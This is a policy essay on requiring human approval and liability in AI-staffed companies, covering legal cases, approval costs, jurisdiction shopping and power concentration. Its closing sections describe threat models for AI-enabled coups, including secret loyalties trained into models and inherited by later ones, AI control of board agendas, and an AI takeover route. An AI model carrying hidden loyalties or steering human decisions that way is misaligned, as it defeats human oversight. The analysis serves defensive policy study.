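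Courts can correct the public's first judgment of who is to blame, but slowly. In May 2026, 17 years after the crash, a Paris appeals court held Air France and Airbus "solely and entirely responsible" for it, according to Arab News' *French court finds Air France, Airbus guilty of involuntary manslaughter*. A lower court had acquitted them in 2023. The appeals court said they should have acted sooner on sensor icing and poor pilot training, Airways reports. Each company received the maximum fine of €225,000, or less than €1,000 per death.

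### What the safety driver could have done

In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. Rafaela Vasquez sat behind the wheel to take over if the system failed. The federal accident report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (NTSB, 2019), allows a fairly precise comparison of what Vasquez and Uber could each have done.

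The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her variously as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicyclist. Each time the classification changed, it disregarded her earlier positions, so it could not predict her path. It detected an emergency with 1.2 seconds left. Uber had programmed it to delay hard braking for a second, in case of a false alarm, and then not to brake hard if a crash was unavoidable. Uber had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking because of possible radar interference.

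That left Vasquez, who had spent nearly a third of the trip looking down. The investigators found that she was streaming a television show on her phone, although her lawyers said she was looking at a work messaging program. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and could probably have prevented the death, so Vasquez deserved some of the blame. The investigators named her distraction as the probable cause.

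But they also concluded that humans are "very poor" at watching automation for failures, and that Uber had done too little about this. Five months before the crash, the company had removed the second operator from its cars. The remaining operator had to look away from the road to record events on a tablet. Uber had cameras pointed at its drivers, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. After the crash, Uber brought back the second operator, reactivated the factory brakes and installed cameras that send an alert when a driver looks away for several seconds. Any of these measures might have saved Herzberg, and Vasquez had no power to order them.

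A prosecutor found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber, Wamsley reports in *Uber Not Criminally Liable in Death of Woman Hit by Self-Driving Car*. Vasquez, the backup driver, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and got three years' supervised probation. Her lawyer told the judge that with one person in the car, a crash was "not a question of if but when", according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). But Uber lost permission to test in Arizona, which probably influenced its managers more than the prosecution of an employee did.

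### Why liability might create control

The opposite theory assumes that the person can turn down the job. Someone who could lose her house over a bad decision will want time, staff and independent advice before approving anything. If the company refuses, she won't take the job, so the company has to give her some control to hire her. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, liability increases what she gains from checking, so she chooses a higher E.

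There is good historical evidence that personal risk makes managers more careful. *For Richer, for Poorer* (Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran, 2021) studies New England banks between 1867 and 1880. New laws had protected wives' property from their husbands' creditors, but only in marriages that began after the laws passed, so otherwise similar bankers had different amounts to lose. Banks whose managers had married after the change borrowed more, broke lending rules more often and lost more in the depression of the 1870s. However, these managers already ran their banks, so the study doesn't show that liability gives control to people who lack it.

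### Chief executives who certify accounts

Congress passed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom that the companies' leaders said they had not known about. The law requires the chief executive and the finance chief of every listed company to certify each quarterly and annual report. They must state that they have read the report and that, to their knowledge, it contains no important falsehood. They must also state that they have set up controls to bring important information to them, tested those controls, and told the auditors about any serious weakness. An executive who knowingly certifies a false report can get up to ten years in prison, or up to twenty for doing so willfully.

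The statement about controls is the part most worth copying because it obliges the signer to build a way of finding things out, which addresses E directly. Many chief executives responded by making the managers below them sign similar statements. This can reveal problems, but it can also lead each person to rely on the signatures of those below them.

Cohen, Dey and Lys (2008) found that after the act, companies manipulated their accounting estimates less but did more "real earnings management", such as cutting research or offering discounts to bring sales forward. Managers seem to have moved from methods that could make a certified report false to choices that hurt the business but leave the report accurate. Other rules changed at the same time, so certification may explain only part of the shift. Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem (2007) studied an earlier order, which required the heads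 of more than 900 large companies to swear to their accounts in 2002. Share prices hardly reacted to whether a company's head had certified its accounts, perhaps because investors already knew which companies to distrust.

Prosecutors have rarely used the criminal penalties. In the best-known case, all five former finance chiefs of the hospital company HealthSouth pleaded guilty to taking part in a fraud of about $2.7 billion. Its chief executive, Richard Scrushy, said he had not known about it, and a jury acquitted him in 2005. A law that punishes executives only for statements they know are false gives them a reason to avoid finding out the truth.

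Another section of the act weakens that reason. If misconduct forces a company to correct its accounts, the securities regulator can reclaim the chief executive's bonus and profits from share sales, even if the executive did nothing wrong. Maynard Jenkins, the former head of the car-parts retailer CSK Auto, returned $2.8 million in 2011 although the regulator had not accused him of taking part in the fraud. The rule takes back a gain rather than punishing a person, so it seems fair to apply it without proof of fault.

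### A named manager for each part of a bank

Britain had a similar problem after the 2008 financial crisis, because bank executives could say that a committee or somebody else was responsible for a failure. The Senior Managers Regime, in force since 2016, introduced the written statements of managers' responsibilities. If the bank breaks a rule in a manager's area, regulators can punish the manager for not taking the steps reasonably expected of a person in that job. Unlike the American criminal penalty, this covers a manager who should have known. Parliament originally made managers prove they had acted reasonably, but moved the burden of proof to the regulator before the rule took effect.

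In a 2020 evaluation by the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks, about 95% of firms surveyed said the regime had improved individual behavior. But firms have an obvious incentive to tell their regulator this. Managers can also show they took "reasonable steps" partly by keeping good records, so some of the improvement may be paperwork.

By spring 2023, seven years after the regime began, the regulators had publicly fined only two senior managers under its conduct rules. Jes Staley, the head of Barclays, paid about £640,000 in 2018 for trying to identify a whistleblower. Carlos Abarca, the chief information officer of TSB, paid £81,620 in 2023 over a failed move to a new computer system that had locked customers out of their accounts. The regulator held that Abarca should have made sure the bank tested a supplier's written assurance that it was ready. His case is the more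 useful precedent for AI, because an officer who accepts an AI supplier's assurances could fail in the same way.

In July 2025 the Treasury and the regulators proposed to halve the regime's burden on firms. Fewer posts would need a regulator's approval in advance, and a temporary replacement could stay in post for longer while an application was pending. The proposals kept the named areas and the duty to take reasonable steps. The regime would therefore rely more on liability, since regulators would approve fewer people before they started. The regulators planned final rules on the early changes for mid-2026.

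### When it pays to sign anything

Liability can give a person control if she has the power to refuse, can use it without being punished, and can tell when she should. The Air France crew had full authority but could not tell what was happening. A nurse may recognize a bad recommendation but fear losing her job if she overrides it. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) likewise finds that failures are often outside the human's control. It suggests that the law should assign responsibility according to the human's role in the system, to avoid "scapegoating".

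Money can also defeat the theory. Suppose a company offers someone $200,000 a year to be its human director, and her next-best job pays $60,000. If she signs everything unread, she has a 5% chance each year of a $5 million penalty. Careful checking would cut that to 1%. Her expected loss is

p × min(F, A),

where p is the chance of the penalty, F its size and A what she owns, because nobody can collect more than that.

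| | Figurehead with $50,000 | Executive with $6 million | Same executive, fully insured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra pay | $140,000 | $140,000 | $140,000 |
| Expected loss if she signs unread | $2,500 | $250,000 | $0 |
| Expected loss if she checks | $500 | $50,000 | $0 |
| Most that checking is worth to her | $2,000 | $200,000 | $0 |

As the theory predicts, the executive would refuse to sign without reading, but would accept the job if checking cost her less than $90,000 a year. The figurehead would sign anything. Even if she were certain to be penalized at the end of the year, she would lose $50,000 and still be $90,000 better off, leaving aside her reputation and later earnings. Raising the penalty to $50 million would not affect her.

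Prison is a stronger threat because it doesn't depend on wealth. A 5% chance of prison would deter the figurehead if she dreaded a sentence as much as losing about $2.75 million, as many people would. But courts usually require proof that a person knew of the wrongdoing or was reckless, and a figurehead can arrange to know nothing. Fines also deter less if an employer or insurer pays them, so British regulators forbid banks to pay or insure the fines imposed on their managers.

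### Matching liability to control

Joint liability would let a victim claim the full loss from either the owner or the signer. Since a signer hired as a front can rarely cover a serious loss, the owner would usually pay nearly all of it, and so would have a reason to hire someone who notices mistakes. The law could also excuse a signer who asked in writing for evidence or time and did not get it, which would encourage signers to ask and owners to agree.

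*Humans Outside the Loop* would go further and shift liability from the people who use or supervise an AI product to the people who make the choices behind it. It notes that suppliers often limit their liability by contract, so they answer for less of the harm they cause. Shifting liability makes sense for faults that only a supplier could find, but less so when a company switches off a safeguard, as Uber did with the factory brakes.

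**Compulsory insurance** would pay victims when both owner and signer are poor. An insurer could also charge less if the company's reviewers catch most planted errors, or refuse to cover a director of 300 other companies. But the policy should cover the company's debts to victims and still leave the signer with some personal loss, or she will end up in the right-hand column of the table.

**Protection for workers** deals with people who can't safely refuse. Liz Ortega, a member of California's Assembly, told Capitol Weekly that health workers face a "double bind": they may get the blame if they follow a wrong AI recommendation, and risk retaliation if they override it. California law already stops companies from arguing in court that an AI system caused harm on its own, but it doesn't stop them from arguing that a nurse should have overridden the system.

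Suppose an AI system recommends ten times the right dose and a nurse gives it. Under Ortega's bill, according to the final text in GovBuddy's *AB 2575* (2026), the hospital and the software maker could not have argued that her failure to override the system broke the link between their conduct and the harm. The bill would also have barred employers from punishing workers solely for overriding the AI or for relying on it. Both protections matter because workers who could be punished only for overriding the AI would tend to follow its recommendations.

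Under the bill, a patient could still have sued the nurse for malpractice, and the hospital could still have argued that she shared the fault. The bill was therefore narrower than some descriptions suggest, such as Khan's statement that it would protect health workers from liability. The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted that an earlier version would also have required employers to give workers information about the AI tools. The final text dropped this requirement, so it would have made refusing safer but would not have helped workers judge when to refuse.

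Governor Newsom vetoed AB 2575 on September 30, 2026. In his veto message, he objected that the state's labor commissioner would have to decide questions about clinical standards, and he did not discuss the liability rule, according to Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026). The objection has some force, because although the bill said the commissioner need not rule on whether a worker had met the standard of care, an employer could have used the worker's alleged failure to do so as a defense. On the same day, Newsom signed AB 1979, which requires health facilities to take reasonable steps to preserve clinicians' independent judgment. Clinicians therefore keep the right to disagree with the software, but they don't get the protection AB 2575 would have given them when they exercise that right.

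### What the human is for

Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, argue that lawmakers should decide what a human is supposed to do before requiring one. They warn against assuming that adding a person to a machine combines the strengths of both. The person might be there to correct errors, take over in an emergency, explain decisions, treat people with dignity, slow the process down, or be answerable for the result. Each purpose calls for a different kind of person and different working conditions, so they want policymakers to "regulate the human-in-the-loop system" rather than just insert a human.

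Uber gave Vasquez at least two of these jobs, emergency driver and error spotter, along with a tablet that made both harder. A law requiring a "responsible human" in an AI-staffed company could likewise mean someone who finds mistakes or someone for victims to sue. Heavy personal liability might only make the person looking for mistakes refuse good decisions along with bad ones. Victims need someone who can pay, usually an insured owner.

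## What do human-approval rules cost, and can firms escape them by moving?

An approver with enough time, independent evidence and protection from blame is expensive, and a rival in another country may not have to employ one. Human approval adds wages and delay, and sometimes leads to worse decisions.

Wages are the easiest cost to estimate. A firm that makes a million decisions a day and sends 0.1% of them to people pays for 1,000 reviews. At $10 each, that comes to $10,000 a day, or one cent for every decision the firm makes. If people reviewed every decision, the firm would pay $10 for each, which is trivial for a mortgage but more than the profit on many online orders.

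Decisions get worse when humans overrule an AI that has better judgment than they do. Reviewers who always overruled a more accurate AI, as in the earlier example, would add 150 errors per 1,000 decisions. At $500 each, those errors would cost $75,000, over seven times the reviewers' wages. The reviewers could avoid this by always agreeing with the AI, but then the firm would pay their wages and delay its decisions for no benefit.

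### Why delay matters more as AI gets faster

Suppose an AI system takes two hours to prepare a decision and a human takes six hours to approve it, mostly because it waits in a queue. The total time is

w/s + a,

where w is the AI's original working time, s is how many times faster it has become, and a is the time for approval. At first the total is eight hours. When the AI becomes ten times faster, the total falls only to 6.2 hours, and no improvement in the AI can ever bring it below six. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who made a similar point in 1967 about computers with many processors.

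| | Original AI | AI ten times faster |
|---|---|---|
| AI's work | 2 hours | 0.2 hours |
| Human approval | 6 hours | 6 hours |
| Total | 8 hours | 6.2 hours |
| Approval's share of the total | 75% | 97% |
| A rival that skips approval is | 4 times as fast | 31 times as fast |

The wait for approval is six hours in both columns, so a customer who needs an answer by next week still gets it in time. The ratio matters when each decision depends on the one before. If designing a product takes 50 decisions in a row, the faster AI needs 310 hours with approvals and 10 without them. If the decisions are independent, the AI can work on the next one while it waits, and the firm makes as many decisions each week as it would without approvals.

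A firm can shorten the queue by hiring more approvers, although some of them will sit idle at quiet times. It can also ask for approval less often. If one person approved the plan for all 50 design decisions, the work would take 16 hours instead of 310.

### Two people on every train

Transport has had similar rules for years, which offer some evidence of what they cost. American freight trains had crews of about five in the 1960s and two by the 1990s. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Train Crew Size Safety Requirements* (2024) made two the default minimum, normally an engineer who drives and a conductor. Smaller railroads that already ran trains with one person may continue if they notify the regulator, adopt safety procedures and fit an alerter, which stops the train when the driver stops responding. The largest railroads need special approval to run one-person crews, and must show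 that one person would be "as safe or safer" than two.

The regulator estimated that the rule would cost $6.6 million over ten years, mainly for using the exceptions. It counted nothing for conductors' wages, because the largest railroads already ran two-person crews on their main lines. The railroads objected that the rule's biggest cost was the wages they could have saved later. At an assumed $100,000 a year per conductor, $6.6 million would pay for fewer than seven conductors over the decade.

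A staffing rule adds nothing to wage costs when it takes effect if every company already employs the required staff. It raises costs later, once technology would have let companies do without them. A law requiring human approval of decisions that people already approve would also seem to add no wage costs today.

The regulator put no dollar value on the rule's safety benefits because it lacked the data. In 2019 it had dropped an earlier proposal because accident records did not show that one-person crews were less safe. By 2024 it was relying on other evidence: the rate of accidents caused by human error had risen 41% since 2013, some trains were nearly three miles long, and automatic braking systems did not do all of a conductor's safety work. Railroad workers also described accidents that a second person had prevented, including one in which a conductor ran onto the front of a locomotive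 to warn a child off the track.

This is a reasonable case for caution, but none of it compares one-person crews with two-person crews. The debate started after an oil train with a one-person crew derailed in Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, in 2013 and killed 47 people, but Canadian investigators could not conclude that the size of the crew had contributed.

In August 2026, the Eleventh Circuit rejected the industry's challenge to the rule by two votes to one in *Florida East Coast Railway LLC v. Federal Railroad Administration*. The majority held that an agency need not "suffer the flood before building the levee", and found that the railroads were only speculating when they said they could never win special approval. Judge Branch, dissenting, called the missing wages a "serious flaw" and said the agency was relying on largely the same evidence it had rejected in 2019. The Trump administration had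 inherited the rule but defended it, and the train drivers' union BLET praised the administration for doing so.

### One pilot awake

Aircraft makers have proposed letting one pilot fly alone during parts of the cruise while the other sleeps. Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) assessed the proposal for EASA, the European Union's aviation regulator, in *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*. They concluded that flying this way "can currently not be demonstrated" to be as safe as having two pilots on duty throughout.

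A simulation suggests that a pilot takes about 90 seconds on average to notice that a colleague is incapacitated, and sensors are not yet as reliable as a pilot at detecting this. A pilot who has just woken up may think poorly for up to 35 minutes, but a sudden loss of cabin pressure can leave as little as 15 seconds to put on an oxygen mask. A pilot flying alone also has nobody to check their decisions. In one simulator session, a pilot made a mistake when choosing a diversion airport, and the crew corrected it only after the second pilot returned.

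None of this proves that the idea is dangerous, because the researchers could not assess some systems meant to support the lone pilot without details that the manufacturers had not given them. Rutten and colleagues also expected little economic gain, because they assumed that limits on pilots' working hours would not change, while airlines would have to pay for new equipment and training. EASA now wants new cockpit technology proven on flights with two pilots first. Goytia (2025) reports in *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030* that the agency has moved its decision from 2027 to 2030.

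Both regulators expect whoever wants to remove a person to prove that doing so is safe, which takes a long time when accidents are rare. If two-person crews have one serious accident per million trips, one-person crews would have to make about three million trips without one before a regulator could be 95% confident that they do no worse. A regulator would find it about as hard to prove that the second person is necessary, so the outcome depends heavily on who has to provide the proof.

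The evidence could build up faster for office decisions. A firm that makes a million of them a day could keep its approvers for a year and count how many errors they catch, much as EASA plans to test new cockpits with both pilots present. That would work for mistakes that come to light quickly, such as wrong payments, but not for a bad strategy that takes ten years to fail.

### Where a company is registered and where it does business

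American railroads can't escape the crew rule by registering abroad, because their tracks are in the United States. They could still lose business to trucks, and according to a study the rail industry submitted, automation might give trucking companies an advantage in labor costs.

Many other companies have more choice. A business can usually register wherever it likes, and the law of that place governs its internal affairs, such as who may be a director and what shareholders must vote on. A company with all its staff in Ohio can be a Delaware corporation, so Ohio's proposed ban on AI officers might not apply to it. But the law of the place where a company does business with its customers governs how it treats them. If the same company refused loans to people in Germany, it would have to obey the EU's rules on automated decisions, and if it designed a bridge in Missouri, it would need an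 engineer with a Missouri license.

Rules on reserved offices are therefore the easiest to escape by moving, and rules on reserved acts are among the hardest. Rules on reserved decisions vary, because a country can protect its own residents from automated loan refusals but has little control over how a foreign company decides on its mergers.

A Danish couple registered a company called Centros in Britain, where it did no business, to avoid Denmark's minimum capital requirement. In 1999 the EU's highest court ruled that Denmark had to let the company open a Danish branch anyway. Tens of thousands of businesses from other European countries then registered British companies, and in 2008 Germany introduced a type of company that needed only one euro of capital.

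### Ships under foreign flags

The country whose flag a merchant ship flies sets many of the rules on board. An open registry accepts foreign-owned ships and requires little connection to the country. In the 1920s, some American owners moved their ships to Panama's registry, partly to avoid American labor rules and partly to serve alcohol during Prohibition.

The ten largest open registries now hold 55% of the world's merchant tonnage, and Liberia alone has 18.1%, according to ISL's *Over 55% of the global merchant fleet sails under an open flag*. Owners also move between registries. UNCTAD's *Maritime and other transport* (2026) shows that Liberia's registry has grown quickly since 2018, while Panama's has stayed about the same size over the past decade.

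Port inspections are the main answer to this. In 1982, maritime authorities from 14 European countries agreed to inspect foreign ships in their ports, and other regions later made similar agreements. Inspectors check whether a ship meets international safety and labor treaties, whatever flag it flies, and can detain it until the owner fixes its faults. The authorities also publish each flag's record, and ships from badly performing registries get more inspections. An owner loses money while a ship sits in port, so a registry that tolerates unsafe ships loses customers. Liberia and the Marshall Islands have had good records for years.

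The worst operators look for flag states that regulate ships less strictly. *The Top Registries and Ship Owning Nations of the World* reports a surge in ships that keep changing flags and a "shadow fleet" that has grown as sanctions increased. Some ships use registries that don't legally exist. UNCTAD's *2025 Review of maritime transport* (2025) describes work on this problem at the International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency.

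Inspections work because most countries have accepted the same treaties, but those treaties let the flag country decide each ship's minimum crew. An inspector in Rotterdam can check that a ship has the number of people on its certificate but generally can't demand more. Inspectors could enforce an international standard for human approval in the same way, but governments would have to agree on it first. They could set one for ships in the shipping agency's draft code for autonomous ships.

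### Competition between American states

About two thirds of the 500 largest American companies are incorporated in Delaware, and their fees and taxes provide more than a fifth of the state's revenue. In 1974 the legal scholar William Cary argued that competition for this revenue produced a race to the bottom, because managers choose where to incorporate and prefer states with lenient laws. Ralph Winter replied in 1977 that investors would pay less for shares in a badly governed company, so managers who needed to raise money would choose states with good laws.

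Daines (2001) found that companies incorporated in Delaware were worth more than similar companies incorporated elsewhere, but Subramanian (2004) found that the difference applied only to smaller firms and had disappeared by the late 1990s.

Delaware responds to the threat of losing companies. In 2024 Tesla moved its registration to Texas after a Delaware judge cancelled Elon Musk's pay package, a ruling that Delaware's supreme court later reversed. A few other well-known companies left or considered leaving. In March 2025, Delaware's legislature made it harder for shareholders to challenge deals with a controlling owner.

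A state might similarly drop the requirement for human directors, and if even one did, every American company would have the option. But few would have much reason to move, because one human director satisfies the rule. A company that wants AI to run everything can hire a figurehead cheaply, and more easily than it can change states. Rules that do more to keep humans in control also give companies more reason to leave. If the law required a well-informed director with time to do the job, for example, moving would save much more.

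Argentina's government is competing in the same way, by promising to leave AI unregulated and offering a low tax rate. According to PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss* (2026), it is also offering to let shareholders choose which governance law applies to their company.

### Attaching the rule to something the company needs

A country can apply its approval rule to anyone who sells there. The EU's privacy law, for example, covers foreign companies that offer goods or services to people in the EU, and its AI Act can apply when a foreign system's output is used there. Companies sometimes follow strict European rules everywhere because making two versions of a product costs too much. They are less likely to do this with human approval, since a company can easily send European loan refusals to a person and automate the rest.

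Restricting market access also works poorly for decisions that customers never see. A shirt from an AI-managed factory looks like any other shirt. An importing country could demand records of who approved what, but it would have to trust foreign auditors, and exporters might challenge the demand under trade law.

A country can use banks to enforce its rules well beyond its borders. Under a 2010 law, the United States told foreign banks to report accounts held by Americans or lose 30% of certain payments from American sources. More than 100 governments agreed to cooperate. A large country could use similar pressure against companies that ignored its approval rules, but a small one could not, since banks can afford to lose its business.

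Insurers already do some of this work in shipping, because many ports turn away tankers without proof of insurance against oil spills. An insurer could likewise refuse to cover an AI-run company without competent approvers. But insurers care about human control only if it reduces claims. In Anthropic's experiment, software blocked far more dangerous commands than people did, so an insurer aware of this result would probably charge companies less if they removed their human approvers.

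Public contracts are simpler to use. Governments in rich countries spend roughly an eighth of national income on goods and services from suppliers, and they can require human approval as a condition of bidding. That requirement doesn't cover companies that never sell to the government, though a supplier that sets up an approval process for one large customer may find it cheap to extend to its other customers.

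If many countries adopt approval rules, a company that operates in ten of them might need ten approvals for one decision. Mutual recognition would let one approval count everywhere, but companies would then seek it in the country with the laxest approvers. Aviation has partly solved this problem. The United States assesses whether other countries' regulators meet international standards, and airlines from a country that fails can't add routes to the United States. Countries that recognized one another's approvals could similarly assess how each country supervises its approvers, and stop recognizing approvals from a country that let its approvers sign thousands a day.

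A treaty can also reduce what a country gains by being lax. Under a tax agreement that more than 130 countries reached in 2021, if a country taxes a large multinational at less than 15%, other countries may collect the difference. Similarly, if a company's home country didn't require a human approver, its customers' countries could require one at the company's expense. Such agreements can weaken, however. In January 2026, members of the tax agreement agreed to exempt American-based multinationals from its main rules.

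### When does a careful country lose business?

Kulveit and colleagues warn that a country that limits AI when others don't may fall behind. The history of ship registration and the Centros case both support this warning, because in each, owners escaped stricter rules while continuing to serve the same customers.

But strict places can also attract business. Companies pay more to register in Delaware than in many other states, partly because its courts are experienced and predictable. A shipowner may prefer a registry with a good inspection record because the ship will spend less time in port. In these cases, whoever chooses the jurisdiction also gains from its standards. A bank might choose a country with good approval rules if that made depositors trust the bank more. A company gains much less from rules that protect strangers, or that keep people capable of running things in thirty years,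 unless someone penalizes it for ignoring them.

The incentive to leave also depends on how much time approval adds. Suppose approval always takes six hours.

| Decision | Time without approval | Effect of adding six hours |
|---|---|---|
| Buying a competitor | 90 days | 0.3% longer |
| Choosing a main supplier | 5 days | 5% longer |
| Changing a piece of software | 12 minutes | 31 times as long |
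| Paying an insurance claim | 1 minute | 361 times as long |

A company that skipped human approval of its mergers would gain almost nothing over its rivals, because mergers are rare and take months anyway. A country can therefore require human approval of such decisions even if other countries don't, and expect few companies to leave. But a company that skipped approval of every software change could improve its product much faster, and an insurer that paid claims in a minute would win customers. For these decisions, people could approve the rules in advance and check a sample of the results, which would cost far less than approving each case.

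Some fast decisions, such as deleting a bank's records, are still too dangerous to leave to sampling. Most banks would keep a human check on such deletions even without a law, since they would bear much of the loss. A country acting alone has the most trouble when skipping approval is very profitable and the harm falls on people elsewhere. It could make its companies wait six hours, but the harm would continue if their customers switched to a foreign rival that didn't wait.

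## Would reserving decisions for humans put power in too few hands?

Human approvers cost money, so an AI-staffed company has a reason to employ as few as the law allows. If the law requires three human directors, those three may be the only people in the company. They would have no human employees who could refuse an order or report a crime. The rule would then give three people control of the whole company, with fewer checks on them than most boards face today.

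Employees sometimes stop their superiors. In 2002 Cynthia Cooper, WorldCom's head of internal audit, and her team uncovered a $3.8 billion accounting fraud after the finance chief had asked her to delay the audit. In December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the parliament. The special forces commander later testified that Yoon had told him to have lawmakers dragged out. The soldiers did not remove them, and the lawmakers voted to end martial law less than three hours after it began.

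Suppose an unlawful order needs the help of n people, and each would refuse or report it with probability r. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them go along with it is

(1 − r)ⁿ.

If each person needed to carry out an order independently has a 5% chance of refusing, the chance that everyone obeys is about 8% for fifty people but 86% for three. Real people don't decide independently, since a leader can pick loyal helpers and one refusal may encourage another, but the number of people an order needs clearly still matters. Fifty copies of one AI model would not provide the same check as fifty people, because if one copy would obey, the others probably would too.

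### How a few people could seize a state

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, make a similar argument about governments. If AI systems replaced soldiers and officials, a leader who wanted to seize power would need fewer people to cooperate. The leader would still need AI systems that obey, and could get them in several ways.

A head of government could openly demand AI systems that are loyal to the person in office, perhaps arguing that soldiers and officials must follow the chain of command anyway. Someone at an AI company could train a secret loyalty into a model, which would behave normally until it had a chance to act on that loyalty. If the model helped to build later ones, it could pass the loyalty on to them, and an army might eventually install one of these models. A few people could also have sole use of the most capable AI and set a huge number of copies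 to work on hacking, weapons or political strategy, while everyone else had weaker systems.

A rule that only humans may command would prevent none of this, because a human gives the orders in every case. The argument is weaker on how completely AI can replace people. Armies still need people to fuel, load and repair their machines, and those people could refuse to help, but their refusal might not stop a coup that needs only a few units for a few days.

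In the online discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one participant argued that a human coup would make it easier for AI systems to take power for themselves, because the plotters would have to trust their AI systems to carry out the coup and could not easily use other people to control those systems at the same time.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want AI developers to build models that refuse to help with coups, have outsiders check the models for secret loyalties, and share access to powerful systems among several groups. They say governments should buy military AI from more than one supplier and make sure that no single person directs enough of it to stage a coup. Governments should also avoid merging AI development into one central project unless other dangers make that necessary. Leaders might agree to such rules now, while none of them knows who would carry out a coup and who would be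 its victim.

### Counting the groups that can decide

*A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026), published by the research institute RAND, proposes a way to measure who holds the power to decide. It uses social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn members' preferences into one decision.

A decisive coalition is a group whose members can settle a decision if they agree, whatever the others want. It is minimal if losing any one member would make it no longer decisive. Moon and Boudreaux measure how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and whether their members are humans or AI systems.

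People can lose power in this model in three ways: organizations may remove humans from decisions, give AI systems a say, or let AI systems control the agenda, meaning the options humans get to consider.

An invented example, not RAND's, shows the first two routes. A board of three human directors decides by majority. It adds two AI votes, and later one of the humans leaves. The AI systems don't have to be directors, because a board can promise to count their votes, much as Deep Knowledge Ventures did with Vital.

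| Board | Votes needed | Minimal coalitions | All-human ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 humans | 2 of 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 humans, 2 AI votes | 3 of 5 | 10 | 1 |
| 2 humans, 2 AI votes | 3 of 4 | 4 | 0 |

The directors can now pass a proposal without an AI vote only if all three agree, so the rise from three minimal coalitions to ten doesn't necessarily mean that power has spread. If the directors split two to one, the AI votes decide the outcome when they go the same way, which they usually would if both came from the same model. After one director leaves, the remaining two can block a proposal together but can't pass one without an AI vote.

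For high-stakes areas such as democratic government, the military and critical infrastructure, Moon and Boudreaux suggest requiring a minimum human presence in decisive coalitions. On the five-vote board, a rule that every winning side must include two humans would exclude the three coalitions of one human and both AI votes. On the four-vote board, the same rule would give each human a veto, but the two humans still could not pass anything without an AI vote. If lawmakers want humans to be able to act without AI, they need a different rule, under which a majority of the humans is enough.

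The model has an end state in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. Every decision would then need the agreement of all its members, and nobody else's wishes would count. A company whose sole owner is also its only director is already in this state for its own decisions, even without AI. People tolerate that because workers can quit, customers can go elsewhere and the law limits what the owner may do. The same arrangement for a whole country would be a dictatorship, whether the coalition consisted of AI systems or three people.

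In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux argues that people might not be able to leave the end state, because AI systems would have to agree to give power back, people might have lost the skills to use it, and removing AI from so many institutions would be costly and complex. Moon and Boudreaux therefore recommend that organizations check whether they could restore human decision-making. They also recommend tracking who belongs to an organization's decisive coalitions over time, because no single change is likely to look dangerous.

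Voting rules only partly determine how concentrated power is in an AI-staffed company, because someone also has to carry out the board's decisions. In an ordinary company, two of three directors can vote for a fraud, but they also need an accountant to enter the false figures, so the fraud takes three people. If AI replaces the accountant, it takes only two, even though the voting rules have not changed.

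### Why a minimum number of humans doesn't stop agenda control

Suppose a law bans AI systems from voting, so that the three directors keep their three all-human coalitions. An AI system that prepares their meetings could still determine the result of a vote. For example, suppose the directors rank three plans for the company as follows.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
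| Director 1 | Expand | Sell | Wait |
| Director 2 | Sell | Wait | Expand |
| Director 3 | Wait | Expand | Sell |

Two of the three directors prefer expanding to selling, two prefer selling to waiting, and two prefer waiting to expanding. The French mathematician Condorcet described such cycles in 1785. If the directors first vote between selling and waiting, selling wins but then loses to expanding. If they first vote between expanding and selling, expanding wins but then loses to waiting. The plan introduced last wins, so whoever sets the order of the votes can choose the outcome.

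Even when preferences don't form a cycle, an AI system can gain control by making a single proposal when the result of rejecting it would be bad. Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal analyzed this kind of power in 1978. Suppose the directors want to spend $10 million on computing, and consider spending too much as bad as spending too little by the same amount. If rejecting the proposal leaves them with no computing, they will accept anything below $20 million. If rejecting it means repeating last year's $8 million, they will accept only amounts between $8 million and $12 million. The directors can refuse in both cases, but they have much more control when refusing leaves them with something tolerable.

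The simplest way to control an agenda is to leave an option out. Boudreaux calls agenda control the subtlest of the three routes because people never learn about the options that an AI system excludes. Adding more human directors would not help if they all saw the same shortlist. It would help more to let any director add an option, set a reasonable default for when the board refuses, and have someone else search for alternatives. Boudreaux himself writes down his ideas before he asks an AI model anything.

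RAND is developing "agency audits" to assess how a new model might affect human decision-making. Boudreaux suggests tracking how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have and how many tasks the AI handles. These measures would not show whether an option was missing from the board's list. An auditor could check by giving the same problem to a separate team and comparing the two lists.

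### Dividing the power among more people

A legislature could require an AI-staffed organization to divide its reserved powers among people who do not depend on one another. One person might give the AI systems their goals, another control changes to the software, and another have the right to shut the systems down. Someone who wanted to misuse the organization would then need to win over several people. The three would need to be independent in practice, because a shareholder who could dismiss them all would effectively hold all their powers.

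Sharing reserved decisions among more people also gives more people the power to block ordinary work. The rules could make stopping easier than starting, for example by letting any one of these people pause a project for a day but requiring two to agree to launch it. That would suit a company better than an air defense unit, where an improper pause could be as deadly as an improper attack.

Outside members can make the group less dependent on the owner. In Germany, employees elect a third of the supervisory board at companies with more than 500 workers, and half at those with more than 2,000. But a company that replaced its workers with AI would fall below both thresholds and lose its elected members. Lawmakers could instead base the thresholds on sales and let customers or randomly chosen citizens fill the seats. These members would need their own advisers, because they would otherwise depend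 on the company's AI for information.

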